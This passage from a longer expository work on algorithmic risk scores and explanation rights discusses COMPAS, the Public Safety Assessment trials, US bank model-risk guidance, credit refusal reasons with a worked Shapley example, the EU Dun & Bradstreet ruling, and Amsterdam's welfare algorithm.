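Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect due process. Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the ruling but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked lawyers on both sides how it worked and got few answers. Wisconsin's warnings advise judges to be careful, but they are the same for every defendant and so don't identify which cases need more care. In the flat-pricing experiments, the warning that helped people appeared only beside the unusual flats.

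### A wrong answer on a parole questionnaire

A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodriguez in 2016, after he had spent about 26 years in prison and had an almost perfect record of rehabilitation. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported that his COMPAS score was a main reason. Rodriguez found that the evaluator had mistakenly answered yes to a question about notable disciplinary problems, although Rodriguez had not broken a prison rule in years. He could not get the score corrected, and without knowing how the answers were weighted, he could not show how much the mistake mattered. The board released him the following year.

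The Loomis court had cited the chance to check the answers as a safeguard, and Rodriguez had used it. He still needed someone to recalculate the score with the right answer. The company could have offered that without publishing anything, so the case shows the need for a working appeal at least as clearly as the need for a readable formula.

Rudin uses the case to argue that long questionnaires make such mistakes likely. If officials get 1% of answers wrong, the chance of at least one error among 137 is

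1 − 0.99¹³⁷ ≈ 75%.

That overstates the danger to the score. The company has said that its main risk scale uses only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire is for identifying a person's needs. With six inputs, the chance falls to about 6%, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account of which six it uses.

### The accuracy of simpler models

The secrecy of COMPAS is harder to defend because a much simpler model predicts rearrest about as accurately. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with simpler models on the records of 7,214 people arrested in Broward County. About 45% of these people were arrested again within two years, so predicting that nobody would be arrested again would have been right for 55% of them. COMPAS was right for 65.4%, and a logistic regression that used only age and the number of previous convictions was right for 66.8%.

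The comparison somewhat favoured the simple model, because Dressel and Farid had fitted it to people from the county where both models were tested, while COMPAS was developed elsewhere. But a county that fitted its own model would have the same advantage and could publish it.

An even simpler model is a short list of rules. These are the three rules mentioned earlier that were about as accurate as COMPAS on the Florida data, followed by a default:

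1. If the person is 19 or 20 and male, predict arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A defence lawyer could object, for example, that the list predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with no record but not for a 20-year-old woman with three prior offences. Loomis complained that COMPAS used his sex in some way he couldn't examine, but with the list he could have challenged the rule itself.

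Publishing the rules would not settle whether they are fair. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among Broward defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had labelled 45% of Black people as higher-risk but only 23% of white people. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims can be true when the groups have different rearrest rates. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 100 people in one group are later arrested, and 30 of 100 in another. A tool flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second, and 60% of its flags are right in each. It wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who are not arrested (40%), but only 8 of 70 in the second (11%).

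Rudin attributes the gap in Florida to the data, in which Black defendants were younger and had more prior offences. A rule list based on age and prior offences could produce a similar gap. ProPublica also concluded that COMPAS depended on race after allowing for age and criminal record. Rudin disputes this because ProPublica approximated the score with a linear formula, and COMPAS is probably not linear. If the company had published its formula, Rudin and ProPublica would not have needed to argue about whether it included race.

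### A score anyone can check

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) avoids most of these problems. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid for its development. The developers used about 750,000 cases from 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*, from the University of New Mexico Institute for Social Research. The PSA requires no interview. It uses nine factors, covering age, the current charge and criminal history, and leaves out race and sex.

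APPR's *How the PSA Works*, published by the initiative that supports courts using the tool, describes three separate results. Two are scores from 1 to 6, for missing a court date and for a new arrest. The third is a flag for a new violent arrest. The score for missing court has the fewest inputs:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Charge already pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any previous conviction | 1 |
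| Missed court date in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 1 |

Zero points give a score of 1, 1 point gives 2, 2 points give 3, 3 or 4 points give 4, 5 or 6 points give 5, and 7 points give 6. Someone with a pending charge, a previous conviction and one recent missed court date has 4 points, which gives a score of 4. If the missed date belongs to someone else, the total drops to 2 and the score to 3. If the conviction is the mistake, the total drops to 3 but the score stays at 4. Unlike Rodriguez, the defendant can therefore tell which errors are worth contesting.

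APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits staff from calculating the scores by hand, to avoid mistakes, and requires every report to show the person's result on all nine factors. Each jurisdiction writes its own table that converts the scores into a recommendation, such as release with monthly check-ins. This keeps the prediction separate from the political choice of how much risk justifies bail.

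### The trial in Dane County

Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to test the PSA before relying on it. At a first hearing, a court official called a commissioner decides whether an arrested person can leave on a signature bond (a signed promise to return) or must deposit cash bail. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang et al., 2020) describes the method. Clerks calculated the PSA for every case but gave the commissioner the printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. Prosecutors could not steer cases into either group, because a clerk assigned the numbers in order and nobody else knew which came next. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and researchers then followed people for two years.

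Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, reported the final results. Commissioners who saw the scores moved modestly towards the recommendations. The change was clear among people who scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest:

| | Signature bond | Cash bail up to $500 | Higher cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSA shown | 45% | 30% | 25% |
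| PSA not shown | 58% | 19% | 23% |

New arrests or similar events were about as common in the group with the PSA (28% of cases) as in the group without it (27%). The trial found no significant difference in violent offences, missed court dates, days in jail before trial or measures of racial fairness.

Equal outcomes do not prove that decisions were equally good, because commissioners might have made different mistakes that cancelled out. Checking this is difficult. If a commissioner sets cash bail, nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way round the problem. They counted two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who then offends, and cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. If the two are equally bad,

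error rate = share given cash bail + 2 × share given a signature bond who then offend − share who would offend on a signature bond.

Nobody can observe the last term, but the PSA was provided in randomly chosen cases, so the term should be the same in both groups and cancel when one error rate is subtracted from the other. In the trial's interim data, commissioners without the PSA set cash bail in 238 of 943 cases, and 211 people on signature bonds committed a new offence. With the PSA, commissioners set cash bail in 243 of 948 cases, and 202 people on signature bonds committed a new offence. The error rate was therefore a little under two percentage points lower with the PSA, a difference well within what chance could produce. For missed court dates, the same calculation shows a rise of nearly one point. Ben-Michael and colleagues concluded that the recommendations did not significantly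 improve decisions.

Commissioners who didn't see the PSA disagreed with its recommendation in about 30% of cases, and those who saw it still disagreed in about 25%. Following every recommendation would have made decisions worse, mainly by imposing bail unnecessarily. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the commissioners.

### Why a readable score changed so little

Griffin and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores. Validation results elsewhere are mixed. Policy Research Associates found that in Pennington County, South Dakota, the scores were poor at predicting missed court dates and fair at predicting new arrests. In Fulton County, Georgia, according to APPR, people with higher scores were significantly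 more likely to miss court or be arrested again.

The other explanation is that bail itself changed few people's behavior. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If the PSA changed the bail decision in about 6 of every 100 cases, and 5% of those people responded to bail, about three people in every 1,000 would behave differently, which is far too few for a trial of this size to detect.

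*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a flaw in risk scores generally. A risk score estimates what someone will do if released without bail. It can't distinguish a person whom bail would deter from one who will offend either way, because both would offend without bail. It also can't distinguish a person who will stay out of trouble either way from one whom bail would push into offending. A judge who sets bail to prevent crime needs to find the people it would deter, but people who will offend regardless can also have high scores. Reading the formula more carefully wouldn't help the judge tell these groups apart, because it doesn't contain information about how bail would change a person's behavior.

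The same team ran a similar trial in Utah, where judges decide from paper files without a hearing. Utah's judges were much harsher than the PSA, whereas Dane County's commissioners had been more lenient. The share of people who avoided cash bail in Utah was 18% without the PSA and about 24% when judges saw it. Officials in both places moved somewhat towards the recommendation, so whether the use of cash bail rose or fell depended on local habits.

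Such effects may not last. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) studied a large Texas county that introduced risk scores overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect disappeared within two months, so an institution that measured only the first few weeks would have considered the scores a success.

None of these studies compared a readable score with a secret one, so they can't show whether readability made judges' decisions better or worse. They do show that a score can be public, short and easy to check without improving decisions. In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020, four years before the final report.

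### Reasons owed to the defendant

Some philosophers would require explanations even if they never improved a decision. Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, *Minds and Machines*, 2026) sets out her argument that people need to know the rules that govern them so that they can plan around them, and why a decision went against them so that they can get mistakes corrected. A defendant who knows that a missed court date adds two points to their risk score has a further reason to turn up. Rodriguez did not know why the decision went against him, so on this view the system wronged him even if COMPAS makes fewer errors overall than a parole board does.

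The argument supports giving reasons to the affected person, which is different from requiring the operator to interpret the model. It also leaves open how much information is enough. Buijsman notes that an institution can publish a system's purpose, inputs, error rates and biases without explaining its inner workings. People could use that information to argue that a court should not use the system. But someone who accepts the system and thinks it got their own case wrong needs information about that case.

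Human judges are opaque too, since nobody can inspect a judge's brain. The law requires only that judges give reasons, in terms of what they believed and were trying to achieve. John Zerilli and co-authors argued in 2019 that critics of algorithms apply a double standard. They would require the same kind of reasons from an algorithm, and see little justification for demanding the details of its internal workings.

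In reply, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard, arguing that in some kinds of situation algorithms should be more transparent than people. There are good grounds for this in a courtroom. A judge's stated reasons may be partly a rationalisation, but an appeal court can test them, and lawyers can hold the judge to them in the next case. COMPAS gives no such reasons. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that post-hoc methods can't supply them either, because a reason explanation assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which a black box does not have. A badly chosen weight also has a wider effect than a harsh judge, because it affects every court that buys the product rather than one courtroom. And a court can publish a formula with almost no effort, unlike a judge's thoughts.

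Under the Loomis ruling, the judge's reasons are in effect sufficient if they would support the sentence without the score. That works only if the score did not influence those reasons, and a judge who has just read "high risk" may find the rest of the file more alarming.

### Keeping the score away from the decision

Buijsman's own proposal tries to prevent that. He accepts for the sake of argument that only results matter, and points out that an accurate system can still produce worse decisions once people use it. In one experiment he cites, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates with an AI system's help. Those given an 85% accurate system did worse than those given a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

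He concludes that institutions should avoid opaque systems whose output is much the same as the final decision, since these leave people only checking the machine's output. He does not call for an outright ban, and concedes that his argument from results would not count against such a system if it still produced better results. He accepts opaque systems in other roles, as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to them. In one example, a health insurer's system automatically pays claims that score highly and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without seeing any AI output. Every customer whose claim is rejected can get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

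The use of COMPAS at Loomis's sentencing falls on the wrong side of this line. The judge had to decide whether Loomis would be safe in the community, and the score predicted almost the same thing. A court could copy the insurer by automatically releasing people with low scores and having judges decide the other cases without seeing the scores. But the judges would know that no one in front of them had scored low enough for automatic release, so the scores could still influence them. And while a wrongly paid claim costs an insurer money, a wrongly released defendant may injure someone, who could reasonably ask why no judge had looked at the case.

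## Credit models: validation inside the bank and reasons for the refused applicant

The health insurer in Buijsman's example can explain every rejected claim because an employee made the decision. In consumer lending, there is often no such employee. Software scores the application, compares the score with a pass mark and produces a refusal letter if the score is too low. In the United States, bank regulators advise banks on how to check these models and credit law obliges lenders to tell refused applicants why, but neither the advice nor the law requires a loan officer to be able to understand the model.

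### Effective challenge

American bank regulators issued guidance on models well before machine learning became common. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on credit scoring in 1997 and on validating models in 2000. In 2011, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued the much broader *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. It covered any method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates, so it already applied when a bank later replaced logistic regression with boosted trees.

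The regulators described two ways a model can do damage. It may contain a mistake, for example in its data, assumptions or code. Or the bank may use a sound model in a way its developers did not intend, either deliberately, by applying it to a new product, or without noticing, as customers' behaviour changes.

Their main safeguard was effective challenge, which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has little reason to find fault with it. A reviewer without statistical training may miss its faults, and one whom senior managers ignore cannot get them fixed.

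The regulators doubted that the people who use a model could do this job. They welcomed questions from users but warned that users focus on what affects their own results and are less likely to question an output that benefits them. A lending manager whose pay depends on the number of loans will complain about a model that refuses too many people, but probably not about one that approves too many. The experiments on flat prices and X-rays showed that operators often fail to notice a model's errors. The bank regulators' concern was that operators may not want to notice them, which is a separate problem that a more readable model would not solve.

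### What the bank's reviewers check

On 17 April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's cover letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbers the new version SR 26-2. The new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge almost unchanged. Reviewers need expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes. They examine a model's conceptual soundness and compare its outputs with real outcomes, and the bank keeps monitoring the model after launch.

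Suppose a bank wants to use boosted trees to predict which personal loans will go unpaid. A reviewer checks the model's conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. The regulators write that examining a model's theory may be important in some cases, while in others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. The reviewer could plot how the predicted risk changes with income, or build a logistic regression on the same data and see where the two models' predictions differ. Interpretability is one possible check among several. Rudin's proposed mandate would require the bank to use the simpler model if it performed equally well, whereas under the regulators' guidance the comparison is only evidence for the reviewer to consider.

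The reviewer should also ask where the data came from. A bank learns who repays only from the people it lends to. If its staff used to refuse most applicants with a short credit history, the few they accepted probably had something else in their favour, such as large savings. A model without savings among its inputs could learn that a short history carries little risk. This error resembles the asthma rule, with the loan officers' selection hiding the risk as intensive care did. A readable model would help the reviewer spot the error, and so would asking the loan officers whom they used to turn down.

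Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. If the model gave 10,000 borrowers an average default risk of 3%, the bank should expect about 300 defaults. Suppose there are 420. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would rarely move the total by more than about 35, so either the model is wrong or something such as a recession has pushed many borrowers into default at once. The model's AUC might not reveal the problem, because it measures only how well the model ranks borrowers by risk. If the model underestimates everyone's risk in the same proportion, the ranking is still right, but the bank will charge too little interest to cover its losses.

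The bank then has to choose a response, and the regulators mention overlays (adjustments to a model's output that leave the model unchanged), recalibration and rebuilding. An overlay that multiplied every predicted risk by 1.4 would raise the expected total to 420. But if all the extra defaults came from customers of one new website, it would overstate everyone else's risk, and the bank might refuse good borrowers as a result.

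The bank's records would not reveal those mistaken refusals, because a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A commissioner who sets cash bail similarly never learns what the person would have done otherwise. Outcomes analysis therefore detects errors that lose the bank money but misses most refusals of creditworthy people. The regulators' definitions of model risk also focus on harm to the bank. In 2011 they defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences" from wrong or misused outputs, and gave financial loss, poor decisions and a damaged reputation as examples. In 2026 they narrowed this to "adverse financial consequences". A bank could follow this guidance carefully and still know very little about the people it had wrongly refused.

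### Models the bank buys

Many banks buy scores or whole models from sellers who may keep the code, data and method secret. The regulators hold that the same principles apply to these products. The bank, or an outside expert, should learn what it can about the product's design, development data and performance, then keep comparing its outputs with outcomes. If the bank adapts the product to its own customers, it should document and justify the changes.

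A bank can compare a secret model's outputs with outcomes without seeing the formula, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. It will have more trouble judging whether the model is conceptually sound. For instance, it may not be able to tell whether a score it buys already includes late payments that its own model also counts.

The regulators also ask banks to consider their models together, because models that depend on the same data or assumptions can fail at the same time. This is also harder when a seller keeps the details of a model secret, because the bank may not know what that model has in common with its others.

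### Guidance without penalties

SR 26-2 "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. The 2011 text was also guidance, but the regulators wrote that "all banks should ensure" their policies met supervisory expectations. A reviewer who wanted to delay a model's launch could point to that sentence. Effective challenge depends partly on the reviewer's influence, so removing the sentence may weaken the reviewer even though the definition of the job has hardly changed.

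The regulators expect the new text to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and to smaller banks only if they rely heavily on complex models. It excludes generative AI and gives banks more freedom to decide which models to review closely. If a bank considers a model immaterial, identifying and monitoring it may be enough. The argument for this approach is that a small lender with a few simple models does not need a national bank's review department, and that rules written for one may be useless or harmful to the other.

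A bank will normally validate a model before using it, but the regulators accept that an urgent business need may require the bank to use it sooner. The bank should then pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the people concerned what they are, and consider restricting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The regulators do not define "urgent", so their text does not rule out a poor reason for hurrying, such as a competitor's launch. A sudden economic shock that makes the old model useless would be a good reason, because keeping that model also carries a risk.

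The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change to national banks, also withdrew the 1997 guidance on credit scoring. In it, the OCC wrote that the three regulators planned to ask the public for information on banks' use of AI. Canada's financial regulator has chosen a wider scope. Its guideline on model risk, E-23, explicitly covers AI and machine learning and applies to federally regulated banks and insurers of all sizes. It takes effect on 1 May 2027.

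### The duty to give reasons

Refused applicants have no access to this review, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects them by forbidding discrimination in lending and requiring lenders to give reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender must normally tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A refusal must come with a statement of specific reasons, or with notice that the applicant can ask for one within the next 60 days. In the statement, the lender must give the principal reason or reasons and may not simply write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or "failed to achieve a qualifying score".

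The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, adds several details that matter for a learned system:

- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the letter has to mention it, even if the applicant cannot see what a car has to do with repaying a loan.
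- The letter need not explain how a factor counted. "Length of residence" is enough, without adding that the residence was too short.
- No fixed number of reasons applies, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.
- If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an employee then refused the loan, the reasons must come from the employee's review.

A lender that refuses an applicant based on a credit score it bought must also explain its own decision. Credit law separately requires it to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, but listing those factors does not satisfy the duty to explain the refusal. If the lender refused someone because of overdue debts, for example, it has to say so.

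These rules allow black-box models, but they require the lender to know which inputs mattered most to a particular refusal. Lenders with complex models commonly use a post-hoc method to identify those inputs. Rudin's objection is especially strong here because the lender sends the resulting explanation to the applicant as the legally required reason for the refusal, whereas a doctor can treat a rough explanation as a hint. If the lender's approximation names the wrong factor, the letter is false.

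### What remains after the withdrawals

The CFPB addressed this problem in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), which dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), the agency's position was that a lender may not use such an algorithm if it then cannot give "the specific and accurate reasons" for a refusal. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023), the CFPB told lenders not to tick a reason from the checklist of common reasons in its sample letters if that reason did not accurately describe why their model had refused the applicant.

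Both circulars were among the 67 guidance documents that the CFPB withdrew on 12 May 2025 (*Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal*, 2025; *Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal did not change Regulation B. A lender that cannot identify its reasons still cannot send an accurate letter, so much of what the 2022 circular told lenders follows from the regulation. But lenders no longer have an official statement of how the rule applies to complex models, which was also convenient for applicants to quote. NCLC (2025), a centre for consumer lawyers, has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in court.

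The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, lists changes on disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes. The list does not include the duty to give reasons, and the regulation's commentary still required accurate reasons after the changes took effect on 21 July.

One trade article, *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026), reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, largely restoring its 2022 position. But the CFPB's *Guidance* page, last changed on 15 June, lists no supervisory guidance for 2026, and its recent news includes no announcement of the circular. Lenders and applicants would be unwise to rely on the circular.

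The change on disparate impact matters for learned systems because it concerns patterns that no single refusal letter can reveal. A model that uses neither race nor sex may still refuse one group far more often, for instance because it relies on a factor that differs between neighbourhoods. Under the "effects test", a lender could be liable for such a pattern even if it did not intend to discriminate. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that the new rule expressly removes the test. Refused applicants can still receive accurate letters naming, say, length of residence, but they cannot tell from them that the same factor has excluded most of their neighbours.

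The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) challenged the rule in Washington. The Alliance's co-plaintiffs include SolasAI, a company that tests algorithms for discrimination. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, the National Urban League and an association of community developers filed another suit in Massachusetts on 29 October, asking the court to strike the rule down.

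### Which reason is the main one?

Even a lender that understands its model completely may struggle to say which reason was the principal one. Take an invented credit score that starts at 600 and changes as follows:

- minus 1 point for each percentage point of the card limit in use
- plus 6 points for each year of credit history
- minus 20 points for each missed payment in the past two years
- minus another 24 points if the person has missed a payment and is using more than 60% of the card limit.

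Suppose a lender's pass mark is 610 and it refuses an applicant who scores 488. To explain the refusal, the lender needs someone to compare her with. It could choose a typical applicant or a typical person who only just passed.

| | Refused applicant | Typical applicant | Typical person who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card limit in use | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Years of credit history | 2 | 12 | 6 |
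| Missed payments | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | 488 | 622 | 616 |

The applicant scores 134 points below the typical applicant. To divide the gap among the three factors, the lender can start with the typical applicant's values and replace them one at a time with hers. The result depends on the order, because a 24-point penalty applies only when she has both the high card use and the missed payment. Changing card use lowers the score by 30 points if the lender does it before changing the missed payment, and by 54 if it does it afterward, because the change then also triggers the penalty.

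A Shapley value solves this by averaging over every possible order. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of cooperation fairly among the people who had cooperated. Three factors can change in six orders. Card use comes before the missed payment in three of them and after it in the other three, so its Shapley value is −(30 + 54) ÷ 2 = −42. In general, for n factors,

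φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here S is a set of factors that the lender has already changed, |S| is how many it contains, and v(S) is the score after those changes. The sum runs over every set S that leaves out factor i. For card use, S can be empty, contain only credit history, contain only the missed payment, or contain both. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, which gives

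(1/3 × −30) + (1/6 × −30) + (1/6 × −54) + (1/3 × −54) = −42.

The same calculation for the other factors, and for the other comparison, gives:

| | Compared with a typical applicant | Compared with a typical person who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Card limit in use | −42 | −72 |
| Years of credit history | −60 | −24 |
| Missed payment | −32 | −32 |
| Total gap | −134 | −128 |

The woman's main problem is her short credit history when she is compared with a typical applicant, but her card debt when she is compared with someone who barely passed. Credit history ranks last in the second comparison. Both columns explain the same refusal by the same model, and the arithmetic is correct in both.

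The CFPB's commentary allows a lender to identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below either the average of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or the average of all applicants. For a score that adds up points for each factor, Shapley values measured from those averages give exactly the same answer as the commentary's method. When factors interact, as card debt and missed payments do here, an interacting factor has no score of its own to compare. The commentary allows any other method with "substantially similar" results but does not mention Shapley values, so the lender has to judge whether its results are similar enough.

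An interpretable model would not remove this ambiguity. Anyone can follow the four rules above, but they do not determine which factor was the main one. The ambiguity arises because ranking the factors depends on a comparison that somebody has to choose. Lenders could reduce it by telling applicants which comparison they used, although regulations do not require that.

### What the applicant can do with the letter

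The letter might list the applicant's length of credit history, share of card limit used and missed payments, in that order. She might conclude that she can only wait. If nothing else changed, it would take about 20 years for her longer history to raise her score to 610.

Suppose the missed payment is a mistake in her credit record. Its Shapley value is −32, but correcting it would raise her score by 44 points, because the 24-point penalty would disappear too. Shapley values split that penalty between two factors, so they do not measure what she would gain by correcting just one. Correcting the record would bring her score to 532, which is still too low to pass. Paying off her whole card balance instead would bring it to 592, which is also too low. If she did both, she would score 612 and pass.

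The applicant could work all this out herself if she had the four rules. A lender using a black box could find the same answers by rerunning the model with different inputs, but it would have to choose to do so, because American law requires only the list of reasons.

### *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

European law requires more. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. An Austrian mobile phone company refused to let a woman, called CK in the court papers, take out or extend a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her that information.

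The agency replied that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law, either by withholding the information or by failing to explain adequately why it could not provide it. The ruling was final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had given CK no further information since.

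CK went back to court, this time in Vienna. The judges there noticed that the information the agency had given her, including a score, showed her credit to be very good, while the phone company had refused her because the agency's assessment showed the opposite. A court-appointed expert thought CK needed the data used about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges within which different people received the same value. To let her check that this information was true, the expert also wanted the agency to list other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court how much of this she was entitled to.

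*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union on 27 February 2025, gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show the person which of their data the agency used. The agency must give this explanation even if its system is complicated.

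The judges reasoned that the right exists to help people who face a fully automated decision give their point of view and contest it, as the GDPR allows. Nobody can do that effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The judges therefore held that neither "a complex mathematical formula" nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. They did not rule out publishing a formula, and their objection hardly applies to a short points table like the one American courts use for the Public Safety Assessment. But an agency cannot meet its duty by sending an applicant thousands of decision trees.

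They suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The lender could tell the woman who scored 488 that using 20% of her card limit would have raised her score to 572, which is still a refusal, and that correcting the missed payment as well would have raised it to 592. A lender can produce such statements for a black box too, so this ruling does not require an interpretable model either.

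The court also held that if the agency had produced a different assessment for the phone company, CK had a right to see it. The agency would also have to explain how it had reached that result and why it differed from the one it had sent her.

### Who owes the explanation, and who may see the secret

The phone company, not the agency, refused CK. But in December 2023 the same court had ruled, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR. This applies when another company relies heavily on the score to decide whether to deal with someone. Without that ruling, the agency could have answered that it made no decision, and the company with the customer could have answered that it did not know how the score worked. The explanation is therefore due from the organisation that can give it, and a shop assistant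 who reads "declined" on a screen does not have to understand anything about the model.

A trade secret is no longer enough by itself to justify refusing an explanation. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or expose other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret, and the judges held that EU law does not permit such a blanket rule.

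Under the European approach, the Wisconsin judges in Eric Loomis's case could at least have examined the COMPAS formula in private and checked whether his score followed from his answers. Such a review is also the best available safeguard against a false explanation. CK could spot a problem only because the agency's account contradicted the refusal. She could not have detected a false but plausible explanation of a low score.

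### Contesting a refusal

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court's press release on the case, summarises the standard as an explanation that lets the person "understand and challenge the automated decision". Helping people understand a decision is easier than enabling them to challenge it. The experiments that Haag combined are poor evidence of whether people can challenge a decision, because their participants were trying to judge whether a prediction was right. A refused applicant has information about her own case that the model lacks, and may only need to learn which fact to dispute.

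The information she needs also depends on her complaint. If a debt in her file belongs to someone else, the list of reasons in an American letter may be enough for her to find the right record. If she accepts the facts but thinks the lender gave one of them too much weight, she needs something like the European explanation. If she suspects that the model treats people like her unfairly as a group, she needs outcome records for many applicants, because an explanation of her own case will not show this. Those records are available to the bank's reviewers and regulators but not to her.

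A right to an explanation also takes time to enforce. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, and she won a final judgment in October 2019. More than five years later, the EU court explained what that judgment entitled her to and sent the case back to Vienna, where the judges still had to decide what the agency must tell her.

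## Public agencies: a welfare check in Amsterdam and school screening in the Philippines

A borrower refused a loan can try another lender, but someone refused welfare by their city usually has nowhere else to apply. Amsterdam tried to build a machine-learning system for checking welfare claims that would avoid the harm earlier Dutch systems had caused. The city chose an interpretable model, tested it for bias and consulted welfare recipients, but the system still failed its live trial.

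### The scandal before Smart Check

In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Some families fell into poverty, and the government resigned in 2021. In the University of Amsterdam's *Risk profiling by the government* (2026), the AI researcher Sennay Ghebreab said officials had used nationality, including dual nationality, to decide whom to check intensively.

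Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes a Rotterdam system that ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and how well they spoke Dutch. Amsterdam had used a scorecard that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The city's caseworkers read every welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to carry out fewer investigations and find mistakes in a larger share of them. People who receive too much have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping them out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city forecast that Smart Check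 would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### Fifteen inputs and four measures of fairness

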